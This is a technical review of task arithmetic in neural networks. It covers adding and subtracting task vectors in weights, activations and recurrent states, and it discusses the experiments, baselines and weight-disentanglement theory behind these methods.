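# Task arithmetic in weights, activations and recurrent states: what has been shown and what is untested

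## What it means to add or subtract a task

Task arithmetic is a family of methods for changing what a neural network does by adding and subtracting vectors that represent tasks. Each vector is a long list of numbers taken from a model that can already do the task. Adding a second task's vector is meant to let the model do both tasks, and subtracting it is meant to remove the ability to do the second task, both without further training.

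The idea grew partly out of arithmetic on word vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a single word. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that a relation between words tends to appear as a characteristic offset between their vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) used such offsets to complete analogies like "France is to Paris as Germany is to Berlin". The idea also grew out of averaging separately trained copies of one model. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) showed that such an average can outperform the best single copy.

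### Three traces of one small task

Take the task of naming a country's capital. A language model consists mostly of weights: millions or billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. The model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers that multiply them by those matrices, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Fine-tuning means training such a model a little further on narrow data, for example on lines like "Egypt → Cairo". The weights shift slightly, and the shift is one trace of the task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, wrote it as

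$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ lists all the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ lists them after. The difference $\tau$ is the weight task vector, and $\lambda$ is the scaling coefficient. With $\lambda = 1$ and the original model, the second formula just gives back the fine-tuned model, so there is nothing to test until someone changes $\lambda$, flips the sign, adds another vector or starts from a different model.

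A model can also name capitals without any fine-tuning. Given the prompt "Poland → Warsaw, Egypt → Cairo, France →", a capable one will usually continue with "Paris". This is in-context learning. The weights have not changed, so the information that the task is capitals (and not, say, languages) has to sit in the activations, the numbers that the model computes for this one input. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, the activations of interest are those of the residual stream. Each token position has one running vector $h$, and each layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*,

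$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here the $a_{\ell j}$ are the outputs of layer $\ell$'s attention heads, which move information between positions, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. Since the layers work by adding to this vector, an experimenter can also add a vector to it.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, went looking for the task there. They gave the model a prompt of examples ending in a dummy query, so that the saved vector could not contain the answer to the real one, and copied the residual stream at the final arrow, partway up the stack. Then they ran the model on a new query and an arrow alone, and overwrote the arrow's vector with the saved copy. Over 18 simple tasks, capitals among them, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of the full prompt, while the model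 with neither examples nor vector reached only 10–20%. A state used this way is an in-context task vector. (The function vectors of Todd and colleagues are a variant, built from the average outputs of a few attention heads and added to the stream instead of overwriting it.)

A recurrent model stores what it has read in a fixed-size block of numbers, the recurrent state, which it updates at each token, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. In a state-space model such as Mamba, the new state is a scaled-down copy of the old one plus a contribution from the current token. After the model has read 32 country–capital pairs, this state is all it retains of them. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) saved such states from a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and later loaded them as the starting memory for new questions.

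### What a sum does in each place

Adding a capitals vector and an English-to-French vector to a model's weights changes the model for every input it will ever get. For a single matrix $W$ and an incoming vector $x$,

$$(W + \Delta_{\text{cap}} + \Delta_{\text{fr}})\,x = Wx + \Delta_{\text{cap}}\,x + \Delta_{\text{fr}}\,x$$

and nothing in that expression works as a switch. The translation change acts on questions about capitals as much as on translation questions. It does no harm only if $\Delta_{\text{fr}}\,x$ is small, or points in a direction that later layers ignore, whenever $x$ comes from a question about capitals. Otherwise the capitals task suffers interference. And that is one matrix: real models have nonlinear steps between their layers, so the two contributions do not stay neatly separate on the way up. The vectors also have to come from copies of the same pre-trained model, a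 requirement that the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, because the difference between two lists of weights is only meaningful relative to a shared starting point.

Adding the same two tasks in activations does not change the weights. The sum is added at a chosen layer and token position, the layers above process it along with the rest of the residual stream, and it does not carry over to the next prompt. With the overwriting procedure, two vectors must first be merged into one to be present at the same position. Todd and colleagues found that the effect of a function vector drops sharply when it is added in the late layers, which suggests that it triggers nonlinear computation in the layers above rather than simply pushing the output towards certain words. If so, the effect of adding two such vectors depends on how those layers respond to both, which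 the algebra alone does not determine.

Combining the recurrent state from a prompt of capitals with the state from a prompt of translations gives the model one state with traces of both sets of examples, even though it never read one set after the other. From the next token on, each update carries both sets of traces forward and weakens them. Pióro and colleagues average the states, which avoids an unusually large state but also halves each task's share when there are two.

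### Four operations with one formula

"Adding tasks" can mean several different things, and the formula does not tell them apart. Set $\lambda = 1/n$ for $n$ weight task vectors and

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \theta_i$$

which is the plain average of the fine-tuned models. What this average is an example of depends on the data behind the models and on the test that comes afterwards. With capitals as the task, the options look like this:

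| Operation | Vectors | Test input | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Several capitals vectors, each from different examples or training runs | Egypt | Cairo, more reliably than with one vector |
| Multi-task addition | Capitals + English-to-French | "Capital of Egypt?" and "French for cheese?" | Cairo and *fromage* |
| Task composition | Capitals + English-to-French | Egypt | *Le Caire* |
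| Negation | Minus capitals, from a model that can do both | "Capital of Egypt?" and "French for cheese?" | No longer Cairo, still *fromage* |

Pooling is the least demanding of these, since all the vectors are for the same behaviour and averaging mostly has to cancel their accidental differences. Even so, a plain average can fall short of the best single model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times on the ImanageNet photo-classification data with varying training settings. The best single model got 80.38% right and the plain average of all 72 got 79.97%. An average that included a model only if held-out accuracy did not fall reached 81.03%. On five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of images, the plain average beat the best single model, 51.45% to 47.83%. These results don't show that a capitals vector can share a model with a translation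 vector, because pooling never requires a model to keep two behaviours separate.

Multi-task addition and task composition use the same two vectors in the table, but they can require different answers about the same country. A model that now outputs *Le Caire* whenever it is asked for Egypt's capital has composed the tasks but can no longer do one of them on its own. Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, measured both kinds of success on the same merged models. For language, they fine-tuned copies of a multilingual model on five tasks, each in a different language, merged the copies by eight methods, and tested the results on the original pairings of task and language and on new ones. Methods that did better on the original pairings tended to do worse on the new ones, where most scored below the original pre-trained model,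 so a good multi-task score is poor evidence of composition in the language case. For images, the merged models had to recognise or draw a category of object, learned in one visual style, in five other styles, and the two scores loosely rose together. Tam and colleagues suspect that crossing languages is harder than crossing styles.

A more basic reason to expect trouble with composition is that addition has no order, while composed tasks often do. "Name the capital, then take its first letter" turns France into P, but "take the first letter, then name its capital" produces F, which has no capital. Both orders give the same vector sum, so if the sum works, the network must determine the order itself. Todd and colleagues suggest that it may do so when one task selects a word and the other transforms it. On "the capital of the last country in this list", a composed function vector reached 0.60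 accuracy, compared with 0.32 for ten examples in the prompt. But on translating the last word in a list into French, which has the same structure, the composed vector reached only 0.06.

A mixture of vectors can also produce a mixture of answers, which is neither operation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that putting a weighted blend of task vectors into a transformer's hidden state moved its output probabilities towards the same blend of the tasks' predictions. In one setting, the KL divergence between the output and the blended predictions (zero when two distributions match) fell from 0.23 to 0.06. If the tasks were naming a country's capital and translating into French, a result like this for the input "Egypt" would put some probability on *Cairo* and some on *Égypte*, but none on *Le Caire*.

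Negation differs from all of these because breaking an ability is easier than supplying one. Adding a vector helps only if it carries enough to produce Cairo, whereas subtracting it only has to damage something that the capitals task depends on. It is harder to leave other abilities intact. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested this on a simulated robot controller trained on ten skills, subtracting one skill's weight task vector at a time. For five skills, subtraction reduced the target skill's success to 15% or less, while the other skills kept an average of 57.8% of their normal success. Three skills resisted suppression, and subtracting either of the remaining two stopped the whole controller from working.

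In the same experiments, the effect of one operation was a poor guide to the effect of another. Subtracting the vector for opening a drawer cut that skill's success rate to 0% and left a control skill at 100%. Adding the same vector left the drawer skill at 50% and the control at 90%, even though the controller already had both skills. Adding the mean of the two skills' vectors left them at 90% and 100%, but adding their full sum, which is twice as long, left them at 0% and 5%. Subtracting two skills at once, with the total scaled down to compensate, left the remaining skills at 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the small samples can't explain gaps this large.

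### What a fair test needs

Word vectors are a reason for caution, because much of their apparent arithmetic came from related words already lying close together. The standard procedure for solving analogies bars the words in the question from being the answer. When Linzen (2016) lifted this restriction in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word to the computed point was the word the offset had been added to in 93% of cases. For plurals, ignoring the offset and returning that word's nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time. Accuracy on well-known capitals fell from 0.90 to 0.53 when Linzen reversed the questions to run from country to city, although the offset is the same apart from its sign.

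The equivalent worry for task vectors is that any large enough change would have the same effect. Comparing them with random vectors of the same size tests this, and Ilharco and colleagues match the size layer by layer in their image experiments. In the robot study, a random vector of matched size cut the target skill's success by only about 25%, so general damage cannot explain the drop to zero. A stricter test uses vectors that are meaningful but wrong. In the blending experiment, with the task vectors' labels swapped or the vectors rotated within their own plane, the gap stayed at 0.14–0.20 instead of falling to 0.06.

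Negation results can't be interpreted without control tasks. Wang and colleagues compared subtraction with gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at the target task. Both reduced the drawer skill to 0 successes in 20, but gradient ascent also reduced all nine other skills to zero. Subtraction left those nine at 73.9% on average, down from 93.3%, though the worst was at 35%.

The natural comparison for adding tasks in weights is a single model trained on all the tasks' data. Tam and colleagues list this among the baselines that merging studies often neglect, along with the pre-trained model and the individual fine-tuned models. They also point out that a merged model seldom beats an individual fine-tuned model on the task it was trained for, and when it doesn't, the main gain is reduced storage. For activations and recurrent states, the equivalent comparison is a single prompt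 containing all the examples. Pióro and colleagues therefore keep the total number of examples fixed when they pool states, comparing four states built from eight examples each with one sequence of 32 examples.

Lastly, the scaling coefficient has to be chosen on data that isn't used for the final score, because results can vary widely with it. Subtracting the drawer skill reduced it to zero at coefficients of both 0.75 and 1.0, but three control skills were at about 75% with the lower coefficient and 38% with the higher one. Wang and colleagues chose the coefficient for each of the five suppressible skills on one set of starting positions and tested it on another. Suppression held up fully, but retention of the other skills averaged 52% and ranged from 4% to 78%. In-context methods have the same problem when choosing a layer or attention heads, and three established ones use 32 labelled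 examples for that choice, according to *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026). A fair comparison would let the rival prompt include those examples too.

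## The 2022 experiments on adding and subtracting fine-tuned weights

Task arithmetic on weights dates from December 2022, when Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues posted *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. One part of it was a few months older. In August of that year, Ilharco, Wortsman and Gadre (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, had mixed CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and a mixture of that kind is already a scaled task vector:

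$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau$$

With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, this raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks that CLIP did badly at, and changed ImageNet accuracy by at most one point. The December paper allowed negative $\lambda$ and summed several vectors.

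Most of the experiments use CLIP, and the way CLIP classifies images affects what the results mean. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors of one caption per class ("a photo of a stop sign") and picks the closest. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned only the part of the model that processes images, so any version, edited or not, can attempt any task given a list of class names. Their eight tasks cover car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes, and two collections of satellite and aerial images.

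### Subtracting a task

The negation experiment starts from the pre-trained model. (Subtracting a task vector from the fine-tuned model would just undo the fine-tuning.) The edited weights $\theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau$ lie on the far side of the starting point from the fine-tuned ones, where no training run has been, and the test is whether the model loses an ability that it picked up in pre-training. Ilharco and colleagues made one such model per task and used ImageNet as the control. For the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, the average accuracies were as follows:

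| Edit | Eight target tasks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent on the target task | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did, but it lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8. So the damage to the target tasks comes from the direction of the change, not its size. Gradient ascent lowered target accuracy further, to about the level of random guessing (roughly 5% on average over these tasks), but it wrecked the model. Subtracting the task vector also had a greater effect on larger models. Target accuracy fell by 24 points in the smallest of the three CLIP models, 34 in the middle one and 46 in the largest.

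The loss on ImageNet is small partly because of how Ilharco and colleagues chose the scaling coefficient. For each task, they used the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the model's original ImageNet accuracy. The finding is therefore how far accuracy on the target task falls under that constraint.

ImageNet can also understate how much subtraction harms other tasks. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, repeated weight subtraction on 32 combinations of model and task, with coefficients fixed in advance and a second control, CIFAR-100, which consists of small pictures in 100 everyday categories. Their fine-tuning was low-rank, meaning that it restricted each weight change to a product of two thin matrices, so this isn't an exact replication. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the target task lost 22.0 points, ImageNet 0.6 and CIFAR-100 4.2. At full strength ($\lambda = 1$), the losses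 were 30.1, 1.6 and 13.4.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the most toxic comments in a public dataset, which raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model lowered its share from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. A random vector changed nothing, and gradient ascent raised perplexity above ten billion.

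This is good evidence for negation, since the edit beats a sensible alternative that uses similar data. The control is again the weak point, because perplexity on encyclopaedia articles might not rise even if the model had become worse at discussing the subjects toxic comments tend to be about. The result also does not automatically carry over to other behaviours. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) reports that subtracting role-play characters from two language models of 7 and 8 billion weights, at a fixed coefficient of 1, left the characters largely in place and degraded others.

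### Adding tasks together

To test multi-task addition, Ilharco and colleagues summed the vectors of two or more image tasks, multiplied the sum by one scaling coefficient and tested the resulting model on each task separately. They report normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by that of the model fine-tuned only on that task. It averaged 98.9% across all pairs of tasks and was 91.2% with all eight vectors in the sum.

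Normalised accuracy slightly overstates what merging achieves, because the pre-trained model doesn't start from zero. The eight specialists average 94.0%, and the unedited ViT-L/14 already gets 64.8%, or roughly 69% of specialist accuracy. Measured from that baseline, the eight-task model recovers about seven tenths of what fine-tuning gained, in one set of weights instead of eight. That is still a strong result for plain addition with a single tuned number. The drop from pairs to eight tasks shows how interference accumulates.

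The test makes one part of the problem easy, because the evaluator supplies the class names for each task. The merged model compares a picture of a house number only with the ten digits, for example, and never with the 196 kinds of car from another task. It has to keep eight skills in one set of weights, but it doesn't have to work out which task a picture belongs to.

A different use of addition is to improve a model on a task it has already learned, with a vector that somebody else trained for another purpose. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, a text-to-text language model, on four tasks from the GLUE language benchmark. They then found 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face, the public repository of models, tried adding each one's task vector, and chose the best checkpoint and coefficient on held-out data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6:

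| | MRPC (paraphrase) | RTE (entailment) | CoLA (grammaticality) | SST-2 (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 88.5 | 77.3 | 52.3 | 94.5 |
| Fine-tuned, plus best found vector | 89.3 | 77.5 | 53.0 | 94.7 |

All four scores went up, but by very little for so large a search. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, give a sense of the noise on the same four tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, hundreds of times on each task, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation on RTE was about 7 points, partly because some runs failed to train at all. Their best RTE run scored 77.3, compared with about 70 in earlier papers for the same model. RTE's public validation set has only 277 examples, so one answer changes the score by 0.36 points, more than the RTE gain in the table. The comparison is loose because T5 may well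 vary less between runs than BERT, and the BERT figures come from the same data used to pick the best runs.

Choosing the vector on held-out data guards against the most basic problem, which is that the best of 427 useless vectors will look helpful by luck on the data used to choose it. The experiment shows that, for each task, at least one of the 427 vectors probably did no harm and may have helped slightly. It doesn't show that a typical public checkpoint helps, or that a person could tell beforehand which one would. Searching the same number of random vectors, or of extra fine-tuning runs with new seeds, would show how much of the half-point gain comes from searching.

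Of the four operations, this one is hard to classify as either pooling or multi-task addition. The added vector usually comes from a different task, so the vectors aren't several estimates of one behaviour, as they are in pooling. But nobody tests whether the final model can also do that other task, as they would for multi-task addition.

### Analogies

The third family of experiments imitates "king is to queen as man is to woman". Suppose there are labelled product reviews from Amazon, marked positive or negative, and only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. Ilharco and colleagues estimated the missing vector as

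$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{yelp; sentiment}} = \tau_{\text{amazon; sentiment}} + (\tau_{\text{yelp; text}} - \tau_{\text{amazon; text}})$$

where a "text" vector comes from fine-tuning on the reviews as plain text, without labels. The bracket is meant to hold the difference between Yelp's language and Amazon's. They ran it in both directions on three sizes of T5, and compared it with the auxiliary baseline, a model fine-tuned on the other site's labels alone:

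| Target site | Model | Other site's labels only (%) | Analogy (%) | Target site's own labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | T5-small | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Yelp | T5-base | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Yelp | T5-large | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Amazon | T5-small | 87.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Amazon | T5-base | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon | T5-large | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

The analogy improves the score in every row, and for the smaller models it closes around half the gap or more. T5-large gains only 0.1 points on Yelp and 0.4 on Amazon, because a large model that has learned sentiment from one site can already judge the other site's reviews with 95% accuracy. Since one of the parts can do the target task this well alone, the analogy is a small correction for a change of domain and doesn't count as task composition.

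The second experiment crosses classes of object with styles of picture. Ilharco and colleagues took 125 classes that occur both in ImageNet and in a collection of human sketches, split them into two halves, and predicted the vector for each of the four combinations from the other three. With lions and dogs standing for the two halves,

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{sketched lions}} = \tau_{\text{sketched dogs}} + (\tau_{\text{photographed lions}} - \tau_{\text{photographed dogs}})$$

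On average this raised CLIP's accuracy on the held-out combination by 3.4 points over the pre-trained model, about as much as a hundred labelled examples of that combination would have. But the pre-trained model is a weak baseline because it has had no fine-tuning on sketches or lions. Adding the sketched-dogs vector or the photographed-lions vector alone might improve accuracy about as much, without any analogy.

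Park and Cho ran that comparison. They rebuilt the experiment on DomainNet, a dataset that depicts the same 345 classes in several styles, and held out each of the four combinations in turn on six families of models. They then built a second version that should suit the analogy better, with a meaningful split (natural and manufactured things) and a narrower gap in style (photographs and paintings). In weight space, with every edit at the same fixed strength, the accuracies on the held-out combination were:

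| Vectors added | Photographs and sketches (%) | Photographs and paintings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.99 | 87.88 |
| Same classes, other style | 90.63 | 88.47 |
| Other classes, same style | 90.80 | 88.70 |
| Both of these | 91.05 | 88.88 |
| Both, minus other classes in other style (the analogy) | 90.90 | 88.61 |
| The held-out combination's own vector | 92.17 | 90.76 |

The analogy improved on the unedited model by 0.9 and 0.7 points, but it had almost no advantage over using a single related vector. On average, results were better without the subtraction, which is the step that distinguishes the analogy from a sum. At double the strength, the full expression did worse than the unedited model.

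Park and Cho's experiment had little room to show an analogical gain, because their models began at around 90% and could gain only 2 to 3 points even from the right vector. Unlike Ilharco and colleagues, they also didn't tune the strength. The 3.4 points reported in 2022 may therefore include some real analogical gain. But the original comparison doesn't separate that gain from the benefit of adding any related vector, and the one experiment that does separate them shows almost none.

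The Yelp and Amazon experiment is less open to this objection because its baseline already contains the most useful single vector. Garrido-Munoz, Panariello and colleagues (2026) also report gains over a similar baseline in *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies*. They wanted models that read real handwriting in a language for which they had only computer-generated samples. They took the weight change between a synthetic-data model and a real-data model in another language, scaled it, and added it to the target language's synthetic-data model. They set the scale using only languages other than the target. Across five languages and six architectures, this consistently beat the synthetic-data model alone. The weight change also helped languages unrelated to the one it came from, so part of it probably reflects real ink and paper in general. A general "real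 handwriting" vector is useful, but it is easier to transfer than a relation between particular languages.

Analogies that produce a new behaviour outright do exist, in small networks prepared for the purpose. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, used functions that generate alternating tokens, so that the function [5, 42] outputs sequences like "5 42 5 42". They first ran meta-learning, a procedure that adjusts a network's starting weights until it can learn any function in the family very quickly. From an ordinary random start, five training steps gave a small transformer a score of 0.062 out of 1 for matching the intended sequences. From the meta-learned start, one step gave 1.00. They then formed

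$$W = \theta_{[1,5]} + \theta_{[2,6]} - \theta_{[2,5]}$$

and tested whether the result generated "1 6 1 6". Sums of this kind did implement the predicted functions, without any direct training on them. No part of the sum performs [1, 6] alone, so unlike the sentiment and sketch results this is task composition in the full sense. It was much less robust in networks that started from pre-trained or random weights, and pre-trained weights are what everyone else in this literature starts from. The meta-learned starting weights had been shaped by the very family of functions that the analogies are about.

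### Directions, learning rates and starting points

Ilharco and colleagues also found that vectors from different image tasks were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities close to zero. The exceptions were pairs of related tasks, such as the two sets of satellite and aerial images, or the tasks that involve reading digits and signs. The researchers suggest that near-orthogonality lets several vectors be combined in one model with little interference.

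Near-zero cosines between task vectors are weaker evidence than they seem, because even two random vectors with hundreds of millions of entries are almost exactly orthogonal. The higher cosines between related tasks are more informative. Orthogonal changes to the weights can also have overlapping effects on the outputs. Park and Cho compared tasks by how fine-tuning changed a model's image–caption similarity scores, and found an average cosine of 0.227 between different tasks in the same model, and 0.573 for the satellite pair. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute successful addition to weight disentanglement, a property of the model's outputs rather than of the angles between vectors.

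When Ilharco and colleagues raised the learning rate used in fine-tuning, the accuracy of the specialists declined gradually, but the accuracy of the models built by adding their vectors fell much more sharply. Specialists that each do well on their own tasks can therefore still produce an inaccurate model when their vectors are added.

Finally, they computed task vectors at intermediate points during fine-tuning. After a few hundred steps, the vector already pointed in nearly the same direction as the final one, and adding it worked about as well. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, attribute this to the first pass through the data, whose gradient contributes the largest share of the total and stays closely aligned with the gradients of the next few passes.

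In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), Horoi, Wolf and colleagues reran the eight-task addition with the original code and the smallest CLIP model, varying fine-tuning from 2 to 2,048 steps. Adding the vectors of specialists trained for 256 steps gave about 3 points more accuracy than adding those of specialists trained for 2,048, even though the 256-step specialists were 1.6 points less accurate on average. With T5-base on seven language tasks, the long training lowered the merged model's accuracy by 3.7 points. Horoi and colleagues' explanation is that the later steps largely memorise a few difficult examples. The merged model mostly forgets those examples, and the weight changes that stored them interfere with the other tasks. Results obtained with the roughly 2,000 steps that had become standard for this benchmark therefore understate how well plain addition can work.

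Ilharco and colleagues noted that task vectors require models with the same architecture, and that all their own experiments also used models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. They considered these limits acceptable in practice because thousands of public models are derived from a few popular ones. Park and Cho later added task vectors from one vision model to another with matching shapes but different pre-training. The receiving model's accuracy on both tasks stayed at its unedited level, and subtracting another model's vector at half strength changed accuracy on the target task by an average of 0.00 points.

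## Why adding weight changes works, and when it should fail

Fine-tuning a model on traffic signs doesn't constrain how the resulting weight change affects the model's output on pictures of cars. We therefore need to explain why the weight changes from eight separate tasks can be added to one CLIP model and each keep most of its benefit.

An early explanation, which Ilharco and colleagues among others proposed, was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them. Any smooth network has a first-order expansion around its pre-trained weights:

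$$f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})+\tau^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how fast the output for input $x$ changes as each weight changes. Where the linear approximation holds, adding two vectors to the weights changes the output by the sum of their separate effects.

### Testing the linear explanation

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on the eight CLIP tasks from 2022. They put the vectors from ordinary fine-tuning into the right-hand side of the formula, a step they call post-hoc linearisation. Single-task accuracy fell well below that of the actual fine-tuned networks at every model size. It would have stayed the same if fine-tuning had remained in the linear range.

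The nonlinear part might still matter for single tasks but not for sums of task vectors, so they also repeated the addition and negation benchmarks. They included a third kind of model, produced by linearised fine-tuning, which trains the right-hand side of the formula directly and so finds the vector that best suits the linear model.

| Model | Version | Eight tasks added (%) | Normalised (%) | Target task after subtraction (%) |
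|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Unedited | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | Post-hoc linearised | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | Unedited | 64.4 | – | 64.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Post-hoc linearised | 75.2 | 90.0 | 12.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Linearised fine-tuning | 88.5 | 93.5 | 7.9 |

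Sums of ordinary vectors lose 14 points in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one when the linear formula replaces the network. The linear explanation therefore fails, because addition in real networks also relies on the nonlinear part. But the linearised models keep a larger share of their own specialists' performance, though those specialists are weaker, and subtraction removes more of the target task from them. Linearised fine-tuning mostly repairs the weak specialists, and it then beats ordinary fine-tuning at both addition and subtraction. Linearised models seem to have more of the property that makes addition possible, though that property isn't linearity itself.

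### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues named that property weight disentanglement. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with no overlap between the sets. A model is weight-disentangled for a group of tasks if

$$f\Big(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sum_t\lambda_t\tau_t\Big)=g_0(x)+\sum_t g_t(x;\lambda_t\tau_t)$$

where each $g_t$ is zero outside $D_t$ and $g_0$ is zero on all the tasks' inputs. On a picture of a traffic sign, the merged model then gives exactly the output it would give with the traffic-sign vector alone. On an input that belongs to no task, it gives the pre-trained model's output. The pieces $g_t$ can be as nonlinear as they like, and they can also be inaccurate, since the definition concerns only whether the vectors affect each other's inputs.

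Real models have the property to a degree. To measure it for two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined the disentanglement error

$$\xi(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t}\Big[\text{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda_t\tau_t),\;f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda_1\tau_1+\lambda_2\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

For classification, dist is 1 when the two models predict different labels and 0 otherwise. The error is then the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after adding the other task's vector, summed over both tasks. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the error was small near the pre-trained weights and rose once both coefficients went above 1, which is consistent with the best scaling coefficient usually being below 1. The region of low error was larger in the linearised version of the model.

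The definition of disentanglement fits multi-task addition and negation, but not the other uses of task vectors. In pooling, all the vectors share the same inputs. Task composition is impossible in a perfectly disentangled model, because the output for "Egypt" would match one specialist's output, and neither specialist produces *Le Caire*. Analogies are also impossible, because sketched lions belong to none of the three tasks that supply the vectors, so the model's output for them would be the same as the unedited model's. Any gain from an analogy must come from vectors that affect inputs outside their own task.

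### A linear model that fails at addition

A model with two weights is enough to show that linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Let the output be $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and start from $\theta=(0,0)$, so that the first-order expansion is exact. Task A requires output 1 at $x=(1,0)$, and task B requires output 1 at $x=(1,1)$. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest solution to each task:

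$$\tau_A=(1,0),\qquad \tau_B=(0.5,\,0.5),\qquad \tau_A+\tau_B=(1.5,\,0.5)$$

The sum gives 1.5 on task A and 2 on task B. The tasks don't conflict, because the weights $(1,0)$ solve both. The sum overshoots because both tasks use the first weight, and each specialist was trained alone, so neither training run accounted for the other's change to that weight.

A single scaling coefficient can't repair this. Minimising the total squared error gives

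$$\lambda=\frac{1.5+2}{1.5^2+2^2}=0.56$$

and the outputs become 0.84 and 1.12, one too low and the other too high. Separate coefficients do work, but the solution is 1 for A and 0 for B, which amounts to throwing B's vector away.

If task B's input is instead $(0,1)$, its smallest solution becomes $(0,1)$, the sum is $(1,1)$, and both outputs are exactly 1 without scaling.

In a linear model, disentanglement requires $\tau_B^\top\nabla_\theta f(x)=0$ for every input $x$ of task A, and the same with the tasks swapped. The gradient in this example is $x$. In the first version, $\tau_B$ changes A's output by 0.5 and $\tau_A$ changes B's by 1. When the tasks use separate axes, both changes are zero.

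For a linearised network, the neural tangent kernel, $k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x')$, measures how much training on one input moves the output on another. It equals 1 for the two overlapping inputs above and 0 for the separate ones. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that a linearised model can do task arithmetic if it can build each task from eigenfunctions of this kernel that are zero outside that task's inputs. They also tested a CLIP model after linearised fine-tuning on satellite and aerial scenes, and found that the eigenfunctions it used were much stronger on those scenes than on pictures of cars, which served as the control.

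Their most direct evidence comes from image models that start from random weights. When they used linearised fine-tuning on a randomly initialised ViT-B/32, the specialists had an average accuracy of 27.8%, but adding their vectors gave a model with 3.8%, below the untrained network's 5.3%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the specialists averaged 48.5% and the sum reached 5.5%. Exact linearity therefore didn't help, and the separation between tasks must come from pre-training. Their paper left open how pre-training produces it.

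### Addition as one step of joint training

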